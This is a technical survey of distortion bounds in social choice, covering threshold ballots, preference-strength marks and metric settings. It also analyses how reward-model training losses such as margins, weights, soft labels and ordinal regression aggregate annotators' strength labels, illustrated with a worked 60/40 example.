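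When values are 0 or 1, asking each person one question is enough to keep the average distortion below a constant. If there are 100 options and each person likes a given option with probability 0.05, the method asks everyone whether they like the option they ranked fifth. A person who likes that option must also like the four above it, so a yes gives all five a point. The option with the most points wins. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that the average distortion is at most 27 for any number of people and options. The true figure may be much lower, because the bound is 2.6 when people like fewer than one option on average. For common distributions with a wider range of values, such as the exponential, a version that asks one question with a randomly chosen threshold achieves average distortion of order log m, where m is the number of options.

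Worst-case results for a small, fixed number of questions are harder to get. In *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022) achieve distortion of order √m with two value questions. Each person gives a value for their favourite option overall, then for their favourite on a shortlist of order √m options. The shortlist is chosen so that, for any option off the list, at most √m people prefer it to everything on the list. They also prove that distortion is at least of order m^(1/k) for any constant number k of questions, so the result for two questions is the best possible.

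Two things limit its use for reward learning. Such a shortlist is guaranteed to exist only if there are at least about as many options as voters. Developers usually have many annotators and only a few answers per prompt, a case the paper leaves open. The constants are also large. With as many options as voters, the proof gives a bound of 1 + 17√m, which improves on the guarantee from asking for the top two values only when there are more than about 1,160 options.

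### Approval ballots with thresholds

On a threshold approval ballot, voters answer the same threshold question about every option by marking all those worth at least a stated number α, as in "tick every project worth at least 0.1 to you". *Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (2024) credits the idea to Benadè and colleagues, who studied it for participatory budgeting, where residents choose which public projects to fund. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Benadè and colleagues found that threshold ballots reduce distortion to order log² m, while rankings give order √m · log m. Both figures are for methods that may choose by lottery.

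When the task is to choose a single option, one well-chosen threshold gives distortion of order √m with a lottery and order m without one. No lottery based on complete rankings can do better than order √m, and order m is far below the m² of deterministic rules that use rankings. *The Distortion of Approval Voting with Runoff* (Ebadian, Latifian and Shah, 2023) found that distortion increases when approval votes select two finalists and a majority vote decides between them. The paper attributes the increase to the majority vote. A method can therefore collect information about preference strength and still lose the benefit if its last step uses only the order of preferences.

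With several thresholds, a ballot becomes a rating scale, since t thresholds sort the options into t + 1 levels. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, assume that each person's utilities sum to 1 and give these bounds on distortion:

- 2 · (2m)^(1/t) for a deterministic method
- 2 · m^(1/(t + 1)) for a lottery.

For ten options, the bounds are:

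| Thresholds | Deterministic | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The deterministic method counts each option at the lower end of its reported level and picks the option with the highest total. With m options and t thresholds, the thresholds fall from 1 down to 1/(2m) by a constant factor of (2m)^(1/t). For ten options and three thresholds, they are about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. Counting at the lower end understates a value by no more than this constant factor, unless the value is below the last threshold and counts as zero. Those values make up at most half of anyone's total, which accounts for the remaining factor of 2.

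Evenly spaced thresholds can fail to distinguish any of the options. If the thresholds are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, everyone may value each of ten options below 0.25. The method then has no basis for choosing, and may pick an option worth nothing to anyone while the other nine are worth 1/9 each. Latifian and Voudouris (2024) prove a similar result for assigning n items to n people in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching*. If the lowest threshold is 1/(n − 1) or higher, every deterministic method has unbounded distortion. A rating scale therefore needs enough detail at the bottom, where most options will fall when there are many.

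The designs so far differ in how much each person has to report, and Mandal and colleagues looked for the best possible tradeoff between reporting and distortion. They measured reports in bits, each equivalent to one yes-or-no answer. As Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues summarise the result, achieving a distortion of d with m options takes about m/d³ bits per person with a lottery and m/d bits without one, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 options and a distortion of 5, those expressions come to 8 and 200. A complete ranking of 1,000 options takes about 8,500 bits and still leaves a distortion of order √m. Rankings are inefficient because most of their bits record the order of options that have no chance of winning.

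### A random threshold for each comparison

A comparison of two answers takes one bit, and a yes or no on whether the preference is stronger than a threshold adds a second. If the developer draws the threshold at random, those two bits are enough to remove the distortion in the limit. The derivation below does not come from a published source, but it has a close precedent. Amanatidis and colleagues report that Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh drew thresholds uniformly between 0 and 1 for votes on single options, and that distortion approached 1 as the number of voters grew.

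Suppose users' utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let g = u(A) − u(B) be one user's gap between two answers. For each person, the developer draws a new number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and asks which answer is better and whether it is better by at least t. The score is

- +1 if the person prefers A by at least t
- −1 if the person prefers B by at least t
- 0 if the gap is smaller than t.

Someone who prefers A by 0.7 says yes to 70% of possible thresholds and so scores 0.7 on average, while someone who prefers B by 0.1 averages −0.1. The chance of a yes equals the size of the gap, so the expected score is g. The mean score over all users is therefore the mean of g, which is A's average utility minus B's. With enough users, a developer who picks A when the mean score is positive and B when it is negative will pick the answer with the higher average utility.

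In the 60/40 example, the sixty supporters of A would give about 6 yes answers and the forty supporters of B about 28, so B correctly wins. Nobody has to guess how many "slightly better" labels equal one "much better" label, because the random thresholds convert preference strength into counts at the correct rate.

The method can also pick a winner when comparisons produce a tie. In the even split that Anshelevich and colleagues use to show a distortion of 3, nearly every yes comes from the half who care a lot. The 10,000-user population of Gölz and colleagues, in which every answer wins half its noisy comparisons, is a harder test. If everyone answers accurately, the 247 enthusiasts all say yes in favour of answer a, while the others, whose gap is only 0.01, give about 98 yes answers against it. Answer a wins clearly, which is the correct result because it has the higher average utility.

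How many people does this take? Let Δ be the true difference in average utility. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the mean of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value, gives

chance of picking the worse answer ≤ e^(−nΔ²/2)

for n people. For a 5% chance of error, about 6/Δ² people are always enough. That is 600 for a difference of 0.1, and 124 for the difference of 0.22 in the 60/40 example.

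Fewer people are usually enough, because most people with small gaps score 0 and add little noise. The variance of the score is the average size of the gap minus Δ². The normal approximation gives about 17 people in the 60/40 example and about 415 in the population of Gölz and colleagues, where Hoeffding's inequality gives 27,000. Exact values would be more efficient, but not by much. In the 60/40 example, 9 people who reported their gaps as numbers would give the same accuracy as 17 who answered yes or no.

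No sample size works for every population. If one user in 100,000 has a gap of 1 and nobody else has a preference, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss that user, and the developer will learn nothing. Distortion reaches 1 only in the limit of infinitely many users. Gölz and colleagues also prove their lower bound for plain comparisons in that limit.

With more than two answers, the developer can compare each one with the same reference answer and pick the one with the highest mean score. The scores are comparable because each estimates an answer's average utility minus the reference's. With ten answers, the same kind of bound gives a sample size of about 4,700 people for each of the nine comparisons to come within 0.1 of the best average utility 95% of the time. That is a lot of people for a single prompt, although each person still answers only one two-part question.

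### Fixed thresholds

Unlike this scheme, real labels such as "much better" don't use a new random threshold each time. If everybody uses the same fixed threshold and the developer counts only strong preferences, the result can be worse than a majority vote.

A small counterexample, again not from a published source, has 100 people and a threshold of 0.5. Ninety of them value A at 0.45 and B at 0, and the other ten value A at 0 and B at 0.55. A majority vote picks A by 90 to 10, which is the right choice because A's average utility is 0.405, about 7.4 times B's 0.055. But only B's supporters have a utility gap of at least 0.5, so B wins the count of "much better" labels by 10 to 0.

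Asking more people would not change this, because a fixed threshold causes the same error in every sample. If the ten were instead one person in a thousand, with the same gaps as before, B would still win the count, even though A's average utility would be more than 800 times B's. Random thresholds make individual answers noisy, but the noise averages out. With random thresholds, the original hundred people would give about 40 yes answers for A and 5 or 6 for B.

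Counting the weak preferences also fixes this example. Suppose a preference below the threshold scores 0.25 and one above it scores 0.75, the midpoints of the two ranges. A then wins by 22.5 to 7.5. No score is off by more than 0.25, so if all users label accurately, the chosen answer's average utility is at most 0.25 below the other's. With L equal steps instead of two, the maximum loss is 1/(2L), so finer scales reduce it, but only if the developer knows where the steps are.

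Annotators who choose their own thresholds might provide some of the missing randomness. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and were unrelated to which answer they preferred or by how much, a count of "much better" labels would correctly estimate the difference in average utility. However, there is no particular reason to expect such a spread.

The random-threshold method also makes demanding assumptions. People must answer truthfully, but a person who wants A to win has a reason to say yes whatever the threshold. If everyone did that, each score would be +1 or −1 and the method would become a majority vote. People must also share a scale, so that a gap of 0.37 means the same to all of them. Few could say whether one answer beats another by 0.37 without something to measure it against. The developer could adapt Whitfill and Slocum's money question by naming a random price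 and asking whether the improvement is worth at least that much. But a dollar is worth more to some people than to others, so equal prices would not guarantee equal utilities.

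## Rankings with "much better" marks

The counterexample to fixed thresholds let utilities differ freely from person to person. A fixed threshold is much safer in the metric setting, where an option's distance from a person measures how bad it is for them. With two options, one well-placed "much better" mark reduces distortion from 3 to 1.83 in this setting, but similar marks help far less without distances.

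### Strength as a ratio of distances

*Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) defines the strength of someone's preference for A over B as their distance to B divided by their distance to A. A person who is 1 unit from A and 3 units from B prefers A with strength 3. The developer sets a threshold t and learns which option each person is closer to and whether their preference is stronger than t.

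This question is about a ratio, which generally doesn't show how much someone stands to lose. Distances provide part of that information, because the distance D between A and B is the same for everyone. Nobody can lose more than D from getting the option they like less, and someone whose preference has strength t or more must lose at least D × (t − 1)/(t + 1). At t = 3, a strong preference therefore means a loss of between half of D and all of it.

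With two options and no marks, the best deterministic rule is a majority vote, which has a distortion of 3. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that with marks, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of

max((t + 2)/t, (3t − 1)/(t + 1)).

| Threshold t | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.41 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 3 | 2.33 | 2 | 1.83 | 2.2 | 2.64 |

The lowest value is at t = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The two parts of the formula come from two ties that a rule can break the wrong way. We place A at 0 and B at 1 on a line, and suppose A wins.

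- If the threshold is low, half the people may stand exactly at B while the other half only just reach the threshold for A. Everyone uses the mark, so the vote is tied. At t = 1.5, A's supporters stand at 0.4, and the average costs are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, a ratio of 2.33.
- If the threshold is high, half the people may stand midway between the options while the other half stand beyond B, where they prefer it by slightly less than t. Nobody uses the mark, and the vote is tied again. At t = 4, B's supporters stand at 1.33, and the average costs are 0.92 and 0.42, a ratio of 2.2.

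A mark that nearly everyone uses, or nearly nobody, adds little to a plain vote.

The rule that achieves 1.83 is a weighted vote in which one strong preference counts as much as 2.41 weak ones. To see why it works, suppose A wins, and compare each person's cost for A with 1.83 times their cost for B:

| Person's answer | Cost of A, relative to 1.83 × cost of B |
|---|---|
| A much better | lower by at least D |
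| A slightly better | lower by at least 0.41D |
| B slightly better | higher by at most 0.41D |
| B much better | higher by at most D |

Each row follows from the triangle inequality. In the first row, for example, A costs the person at most 0.41 times as much as B does. The two costs add up to at least D, so B costs at least 0.71D. Subtracting A's cost from 1.83 times B's cost therefore leaves at least (1.83 − 0.41) × 0.71D, which is D. The amounts in the table are in the same proportion as the voting weights, 1 to 0.41. Because A won the weighted vote, the savings in the first two rows total at least as much as the excesses in the last two, so A's total cost is at most 1.83 times B's.

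The rule needs only the number of people who gave each answer. In the 60/40 example, let a person's distance from an answer be 1 minus its utility to them. The sixty supporters of A are then at distance 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B, a strength of 1.2. The forty supporters of B are at distance 0.8 from A and 0.1 from B, a strength of 8. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality. The forty strong votes count as 97 weak ones, so B correctly wins by 97 to 60.

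### Longer scales

Abramowitz and colleagues extend the formula to any number of thresholds. For two neighbouring thresholds r and s, with r below s, they compute

(rs + 2s − 1)/(rs + 1).

The distortion is the largest of these values, the lowest threshold itself, and (t + 2)/t for the highest threshold t. If the lowest threshold is above 1, people with weaker preferences do not report which option they prefer, as when an annotator chooses "about the same". The thresholds therefore correspond to the familiar annotation scales. With the best choice of thresholds, the formula gives these results:

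| Scale | Thresholds | Distortion, two options | Bound, several options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points, no tie | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 points | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 points, no tie | 1, 2.41 | 1.83 | 3.34 |
| 5 points | 1.67, 3 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 7 points | 1.56, 2.28, 3.56 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 8 points, no tie | 1, 1.74, 2.41, 3.69 | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| Exact strengths | all | 1.41 | 2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first one or two thresholds. An eight-point scale is barely better than a seven-point one, and no scale can reduce distortion below √2 (about 1.41) for two options.

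Exact strengths leave this gap because they are ratios of distances. Suppose half the people stand at 0.29, between A and B, and the other half stand at 1.71, beyond B. The first group prefers A and the second prefers B, both with strength 2.41, so the vote is tied. But A's supporters would be only 0.41 farther from the winner if B won, while B's supporters would be 1 farther if A won. If the rule picks A, the average distance to the winner is 1 instead of 0.71.

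Knowing how many people feel strongly can give lower distortion than knowing which option each person prefers, as the three-point row shows. The rule in that row counts only strong preferences and has no information about the others. Its distortion is the larger of (t + 2)/t and t, which is 2 at t = 2. A majority vote, which uses everyone's preference but not its strength, has a distortion of 3.

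This result differs from the earlier counterexample, in which counting only strong preferences picked an answer 7.4 times worse, because the two define strength differently. When strength is a ratio of costs, a person with an unrecorded preference has a cost for one option at most t times their cost for the other, so ignoring that person cannot multiply their cost by more than t. When strength is a difference in utility, no such limit applies. Even with ratios, a threshold t above 3 makes this rule worse than a majority vote.

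### More than two options

When there are more than two options, Abramowitz and colleagues hold a weighted vote between every pair. They then pick an option that beats each of the others, either directly or by beating another option that beats it. Such an option always exists. An indirect win takes two steps, and each step can multiply the possible loss, so the bound is the square of the two-option bound, or 3.34 for a ranking with one threshold.

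In 2019 this was a clear improvement, since the best known bound for plain rankings was 4.236. But in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) proved that a deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of 3 from plain rankings, the best possible for such a rule. A developer with complete rankings would get a better guarantee from this rule, which ignores marks, than from the weighted votes.

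However, their rule uses each person's whole ranking, while the weighted votes use only totals for each pair. In *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, Lin and Wang (2026) study deterministic rules that use only the share of people who prefer one option to another. Their best rule has a distortion of at most 3.83, and they prove that no such rule can get below 3.18. One threshold improves the known guarantee from 3.83 to 3.34. This does not prove that the marks are necessary, because a better rule without marks might also reach 3.34. The five-point scale's bound of 2.78 does prove it, because it is below both 3.18 and 3.

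These bounds require a strength label for every pair of options, or 45 labels per person for ten options. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest that in practice only the front-runners would need labels.

Choosing by lottery can also bring distortion below 3, without "much better" marks. In the even split between two options, where deterministic rules cannot guarantee a distortion below 3, a coin toss reduces it to 2. For any number of options, *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) gives a lottery based on plain rankings with distortion at most 2.1441, close to the bound of 2 that deterministic rules achieve with exact strengths. No lottery based on rankings alone can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1126.

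Abramowitz and colleagues leave out lotteries for two reasons. People dislike elections that may produce a terrible result by chance, and nobody can run the lottery several times and keep the best outcome, because the true costs are unknown. The first reason matters less for language models, which already choose their answers partly at random.

A different kind of mark compares each option with the person's favourite. In *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Jerrett, 2023), people rank the options and approve all those whose distance from them is within a set factor of their favourite's. A deterministic rule that also knows the distances between the options can then reduce distortion to 1 + √2 (about 2.41), the lowest possible with this information. To use such a rule, a developer would need a way to measure how far apart two answers are.

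### Marks between neighbours in a ranking

*Voting with Preference Intensities* (Kahng, Latifian and Shah, 2023) proposes a simpler ballot. Each person ranks the options and marks any sharp drop in preference, as in "a over b, and b much over c". This takes at most m − 1 marks for m options, instead of a label for every pair.

*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) analyses this ballot for distances. A mark means the upper option's distance is at most α times the lower option's, where α is 1/t in the earlier notation. At α = 1/2, a person may use the mark when the next option is at least twice as far away.

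Under mandatory marking, everyone marks every gap that meets the threshold, so a missing mark shows that the next option is less than 1/α times as far away. Under voluntary marking, people may leave such gaps unmarked, so a missing mark gives no information about the gap. Voluntary marks cannot improve the worst-case distortion, which stays at 3, because nobody might use them.

An optional "strong preference" box on an annotation screen would make marking voluntary. Requiring a strength label for every comparison is closer to mandatory marking, though the guarantees also require everyone to apply the same threshold correctly.

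Mandatory marking helps, but less and less as the number of options grows. Abbaszadeh and colleagues prove that the distortion of any deterministic rule is at least

1 + 2 · max(α, (1 − α^k)/(1 + α^k)),

where k is m/2, rounded down. At α = 1/2 this gives 2 for two options, 2.2 for four and about 2.88 for ten. Changing α helps only up to a point. For ten options, the formula is lowest at α = 0.70, where it gives 2.41, and for 100 options it never falls below about 2.87.

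The four-option case shows the problem. One person ranks the options W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X, W, both without marks. Nothing in the rankings favours either person, so suppose the rule picks W or X. The first person may be 1 unit from every option, while the second is 0.67 from Z, 1.33 from Y and 2.67 from both X and W. If these distances are reduced very slightly where necessary, no step quite doubles the distance, so the second person correctly leaves every step unmarked, even though X is four times as far away as Z. The total distance from the two people is 3.67 for W or X and 1.67 for Z, a ratio of 2.2.

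Marks that compare only neighbours can therefore miss a gradual decline. A label on the pair Z and X would have recorded it. Strength labels in reward learning are better in this respect, because annotators label whichever pair the developer shows them, and those two answers need not be neighbours in anyone's ranking.

The guarantee is better when people mark a drop near the top. At α = 1/2, Abbaszadeh and colleagues' rule has a distortion of at most 2.5 if everyone's first mark comes right after their second choice. The bound is 2.65 if the first marks come no later than the third choice, and 2.86 if they come no later than the fourth. They think early marks are realistic, since people often divide options into a few good ones and many bad ones.

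They also show what happens if a fraction b of people mark later than the rest or not at all. A distortion of d then rises to at most

d + (1 + d) · b/(1 − b).

Starting from 2.5, this gives a guarantee of 2.68 when 5% of people are exceptions. At 12.5%, the guarantee reaches 3, and the marks no longer improve it.

### The price of ignoring marks

Kahng and colleagues define a "price of ignorance" to measure how much can be lost by ignoring the marks. For the same ballots, it is the largest possible ratio between the distortion of the best choice made without the marks and that of the best choice made with them. Abbaszadeh and colleagues call it the "price of ignoring intensities." A low value would justify developers who collect strength labels and then discard them.

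In the metric setting, the price can be close to 3 even when marking is voluntary. Suppose there are ten options and two people. The first ranks them from 1 to 10 and marks each of the first five steps at α = 1/2. The second ranks options 6 to 10 in order, then options 1 to 5, and marks nothing.

Because of the five marks, option 1 is at least 32 times closer to the first person than option 6 is. Let x be the first person's distance to option 6. Choosing option 1 instead of option 6 reduces the first person's distance by at least 31x/32 and, by the triangle inequality, increases the second person's by at most 33x/32. The total distance therefore rises by at most x/16. Since the total for option 6 is at least x, the total for option 1 is at most 1.0625 times as large.

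Without the marks, the two rankings look symmetrical. A rule may then pick an option from the second person's half of the list, which can be three times as bad as the best one. Voluntary marks thus guarantee nothing in advance, but discarding the marks people have made can increase distortion by a factor of at least 3/1.0625, or about 2.82.

### Marks without distances

Kahng and colleagues study the same ballot for utilities that sum to 1 for each person. A mark now means that the lower option is worth at most α times as much as the upper one. They first assume that everybody has strong preferences in particular places:

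- If everyone's second choice is worth at most α times their first, deterministic rules have a distortion of order α²m² + 1. Counting first places achieves this. For ten options, their proof gives a bound of 55 without the assumption, 22 at α = 1/2 and 3.5 at α = 1/10.
- If every option is worth at most α times the one above it, distortion for a fixed α below 1 is of order m instead of m². For ten options and α = 1/2, the bound is 8.7.

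These results depend on how strong people's preferences are, which a better ballot cannot change. When preferences may be strong or weak anywhere in the ranking, even mandatory marking helps little. For any fixed α, such as 1/2, the distortion of deterministic rules remains of order m², as with plain rankings. If the designer can adjust α to the number of options, the lower bound is still of order m^1.25. At any α, lotteries cannot do better than order √m, which they already achieve without marks.

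A ballot without marks is still compatible with too wide a range of utilities. At α = 1/2, someone who ranks ten options and marks nothing may value them all at 0.1, or may value their favourite at almost 0.5 and each later option at slightly more than half the one before. In the metric setting, the common distance D limits how much such differences matter, whereas with utilities the only such limit is that they must sum to 1.

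The same number of questions could reduce distortion more if they were different questions. A threshold approval ballot, for example, achieves distortion of order m without any ranking. Kahng and colleagues point out that the marks amount to m − 1 ratio questions, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking. Amanatidis and colleagues need only about log² m such questions for constant distortion because they choose which options to compare.

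Discarding voluntary marks can also greatly increase distortion here. Suppose there are 10,000 options and 100 equal camps with different favourites, and the voters' lower choices are spread evenly over the options. One camp marks every step at α = 1/2, and nobody else marks anything. The marking camp's favourite must then provide at least half of each member's total utility, so choosing it gives a distortion of at most 4. A lottery that ignores the marks can have a distortion of 50 or more. In general, for a fixed α below 1 and m options, ignoring the marks can increase the distortion of lotteries by a factor of order √m, the largest order possible.

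When marking is mandatory, the price for deterministic rules is at least of order m and approaches order m² as α approaches 1. Missing marks explain why the price is so high even at α = 0.99, where a mark records a difference of only 1%. Someone who marks nothing on a ballot with ten options must then value the last at least 91% as much as the first, so a rule that interprets the ballot correctly can treat this person as nearly indifferent.

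The most useful kind of mark therefore depends on the setting. If costs behave like distances, requiring a label on each compared pair, with a threshold of 2 to 2.5, removes at least half of the distortion above 1 when there are two options. If they don't, a mark tied to a stated amount of utility is better than one tied to a ratio.

### Do distances describe tastes in answers?

Treating costs as distances restricts how people can disagree. For any two people and any two answers, the triangle inequality requires that

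my cost for B ≤ my cost for A + your cost for A + your cost for B.

If two users are both happy with answer A, and one of them is also happy with answer B, then the other cannot dislike B very much. This is plausible for qualities such as length, formality or political leaning, where each user has an ideal point and likes an answer less the further it is from that point. It also fits factual errors, since a wrong answer can be far from every user's ideal point.

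The inequality fails when one person has a special reason to reject something. Abbaszadeh and colleagues introduce marks with an example about food. Alice mildly prefers pizza to steak, while Bob is a vegetarian for whom pizza is the only real choice. Suppose pizza costs each of them 1 and steak costs Alice 1.2. The inequality then limits Bob's cost for steak to 3.2, which is too low for something he won't eat. The same can happen with model answers. Two users may like the same recipe, but if a second recipe contains peanuts and one of them is allergic, that user's cost has no such limit. Strength labels would be most valuable in cases like these, where a minority has much more at stake than the majority.

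Adding a constant to every cost doesn't solve the problem. If the constant is large enough, the highest possible cost is at most three times the lowest, so the inequality always holds and a developer could call the results distances. But then no choice could be more than three times as costly as another, so a guaranteed distortion of 3 would be worthless.

The ratios also depend on which answers count as having no cost. Suppose the cost of an answer is the number of points by which it falls short of a perfect helpfulness rating. The preference for a perfect answer over one that loses a single point then has infinite strength, yet annotators following NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference would label the perfect answer only "better". An answer that falls short by two points may be labeled "much better" than one that falls short by four, although the strength of that preference is only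 2. Labels based on rating differences can thus order preferences by strength in the opposite way from what the metric results require. To use those results, a developer would need to ask annotators something else, such as whether one answer is at least twice as far as the other from what they wanted.

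## How training losses use strength labels

Developers have built strength labels into the training loss by requiring larger reward gaps for stronger labels, giving stronger labels more weight, or fitting the reported strength as a number. When annotators disagree about a pair, these methods can rank it in opposite orders.

In the 60/40 example, sixty annotators mark A "slightly better" and forty mark B "much better". B has the higher average utility, which makes the example a simple test. Let g be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and suppose training can set g freely without affecting other pairs. The calculations below for this example, and the general results that follow from them, do not come from a published source.

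It helps to look at how hard each label pushes on the rewards. If the chosen answer leads by d, the plain loss is −log σ(d) and its gradient is −σ(−d). Training moves against the gradient, so each label pushes the chosen answer's lead upwards with a force of σ(−d). The force is 0.95 when the chosen answer trails by 3, 0.5 when the two are level and 0.05 when it leads by 3. Training settles where the opposing forces balance:

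60 · σ(−g) = 40 · σ(g), which again gives g = log(60/40) = 0.41.

The total loss is a bowl-shaped function of g, so its minimum lies on the side with the stronger total push at g = 0, and that side wins. Under the plain loss, every label pushes equally hard there, so the majority wins. A loss that uses strength turns this into a weighted vote, which B wins if a "much better" label pushes more than 1.5 times as hard as a "slightly better" one.

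### Margins

The best-known way to use strength comes from the chat models that Meta released in 2023. Their technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), subtracts a margin term m from the reward gap:

loss = −log σ(d − m), with gradient −σ(m − d).

The margin depends on the label, and Meta tried two sets of values:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
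| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With a margin of 3, a chosen answer that already leads by 1 still receives a push of 0.88, compared with 0.27 under the plain loss. Lambert lists the margin loss among the variants of reward modelling, not as the default.

A still wins in the 60/40 example when the loss includes margins. If "much better" has a margin of 3 and "slightly better" a margin of 1, the forces balance at g = 0.40, almost the same as before. With the small margins, they balance at g = 0.26.

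At g = 0, a label with margin m pushes with a force of σ(m). This is 0.95 for a margin of 3 and 0.73 for a margin of 1, so the strong label counts only 1.3 times as much as the weak one. Giving strong labels a larger margin would not raise this ratio much, because the force is always below 1. If no margin is negative, the force is also at least 0.5, so no label can count twice as much as another.

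Under a margin loss with non-negative margins, a minority of one third or less can therefore never win on a pair, however strong its labels are. Suppose a share q of the labels favours B. Together they push with a force below q, while the other labels push with a force of at least (1 − q)/2. B can win only if q is greater than (1 − q)/2, which requires q to be greater than one third.

Forty per cent is above that limit, so some margins would make B win. With margins of 0 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", A's supporters push with a total force of 30 and B's with 38. But if the margin for "slightly better" is above 0.69, A's supporters push with a force of more than 40, and no margin for "much better" can make B win.

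Negative margins for weak labels would remove the limit. At g = 0, a label with a margin of −2 has a force of 0.12, and a label with a margin of 3 would count eight times as much. But developers normally choose margins for another purpose, and zero is the natural value for a label that means "unsure".

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) gives the margin loss a probabilistic interpretation. If a particular kind of random noise is added to each answer's reward, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the chosen answer then has the higher reward. The probability that its reward is higher by more than m is σ(d − m). The margin loss therefore treats each label only as evidence that the difference exceeds a threshold. For example, it treats "slightly better" as evidence that the difference is greater than 1, but ignores that the label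 also means the difference is fairly small.

### Weights

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm. In this weighted loss, each comparison counts w times:

loss = −w · log σ(d), with gradient −w · σ(−d).

The weights are 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as copying each strong comparison into the data several times. The ratio between two labels' forces equals the ratio of their weights, so it has no cap. In the 60/40 example, the sixty weak labels have a total weight of 60 and the forty strong ones 120. The fitted gap is log(60/120) = −0.69, so B gets the higher reward.

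In 2024, the developer INF released a reward model trained with the same loss, but with weights of 1, 3 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3. These weights would move the fitted gap to −1.90. INF's strength labels came from the language model GPT-4o, so its weights did not represent a divided group of people.

Strength weights can reflect disagreement between annotators only if the disputed pairs stay in the training data. Wang and colleagues sent each pair to three to five annotators, averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result. They dropped a pair if those three labels differed by more than two points or if the average rounded to zero. Suppose three people from the 60/40 population label each of 1,000 similar pairs. If one person reports "A slightly better" and another "B much better", their labels differ by four points and the pair is dropped. On average, this leaves 216 pairs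 on which all three slightly prefer A and 64 on which all three strongly prefer B. The total weights are then 216 for A and 192 for B, so A wins. Removing disputed pairs makes the data more consistent, but in this example it also restores the majority's choice.

Dropping weak labels is another form of weighting. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's training treated "significantly better" and "better" alike and discarded all weaker labels. In the 60/40 example, this would leave 40 labels for B and none for A. But it amounts to counting votes above a fixed threshold, which picked the wrong answer in the earlier example with ninety supporters of A and ten of B.

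### Soft labels

A soft label replaces "A won" with a target probability p that A is better:

loss = −p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g), with gradient σ(g) − p.

At g = 0 the push is p − 0.5, so labels near 0.5 have little effect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible targets for a four-point scale. With these targets, the strongest label pushes 1.8 times as hard as "slightly better", just enough for B to win the 60/40 example, with a gap of −0.12.

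The result depends on what p represents. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population prefers the answer. They assume that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A, and prove that any label scale meeting this condition has the same expected loss as plain votes. More detailed labels then reduce random error in small datasets but don't change which answer wins. If 60% of people prefer A, the average label is 0.6 and the fitted gap is 0.41, no matter how strongly the other 40% prefer B.

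For training to favour the answer with the higher average utility, p would have to rise linearly with each annotator's own utility gap. Setting p = 0.5 + (u(A) − u(B))/2 would do this for utilities between 0 and 1. The same loss formula can therefore estimate either a vote share or an average utility gap, depending on the annotators' instructions.

### Squared error and ordinal regression

Whitfill and Slocum train the reward gap to match the amount of money that annotators say an improvement is worth. If w is the reported value of A over B, negative when B is better, then

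loss = (g − w)², with gradient 2(g − w).

The best-fitting gap is the average report. In the 60/40 example, sixty reports of 1 and forty of −3 average −0.6. If annotators reported the true utility differences, the fitted gap would be 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.22, which is A's average utility minus B's. No other loss considered here generally recovers both the size and the direction of this difference.

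A label's influence grows with its distance from the current gap, so one report of 1,000 has as much influence as a thousand reports of 1. This is appropriate if the person really has that much at stake, but damaging if the number is a typo. The cap in the margin loss protects against such errors, but it also limits the influence of people with strong preferences.

Squared error requires numbers, and most annotators supply words. Afsharrad and colleagues point out that developers set margins, weights and soft-label targets by hand, without a model of how people choose labels. They use ordinal regression instead, which learns the boundaries between labels during training. Cut-points divide the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each label. If a label covers the interval from a to b, its probability is

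P(label) = σ(b − g) − σ(a − g).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Its gradient simplifies to 1 − σ(a − g) − σ(b − g). Unlike the margin loss, this loss uses both ends of the interval, so a "slightly better" label can push the gap down if the gap is too large.

Suppose the cut-points are at ±1, ±2 and ±3, and gaps between −1 and 1 count as a tie. At g = 0, a "slightly better" label pushes with a force of σ(1) + σ(2) − 1 = 0.61, and a "much better" label with a force of σ(3) = 0.95. The ratio is 1.56, so B wins narrowly, with a gap of −0.07.

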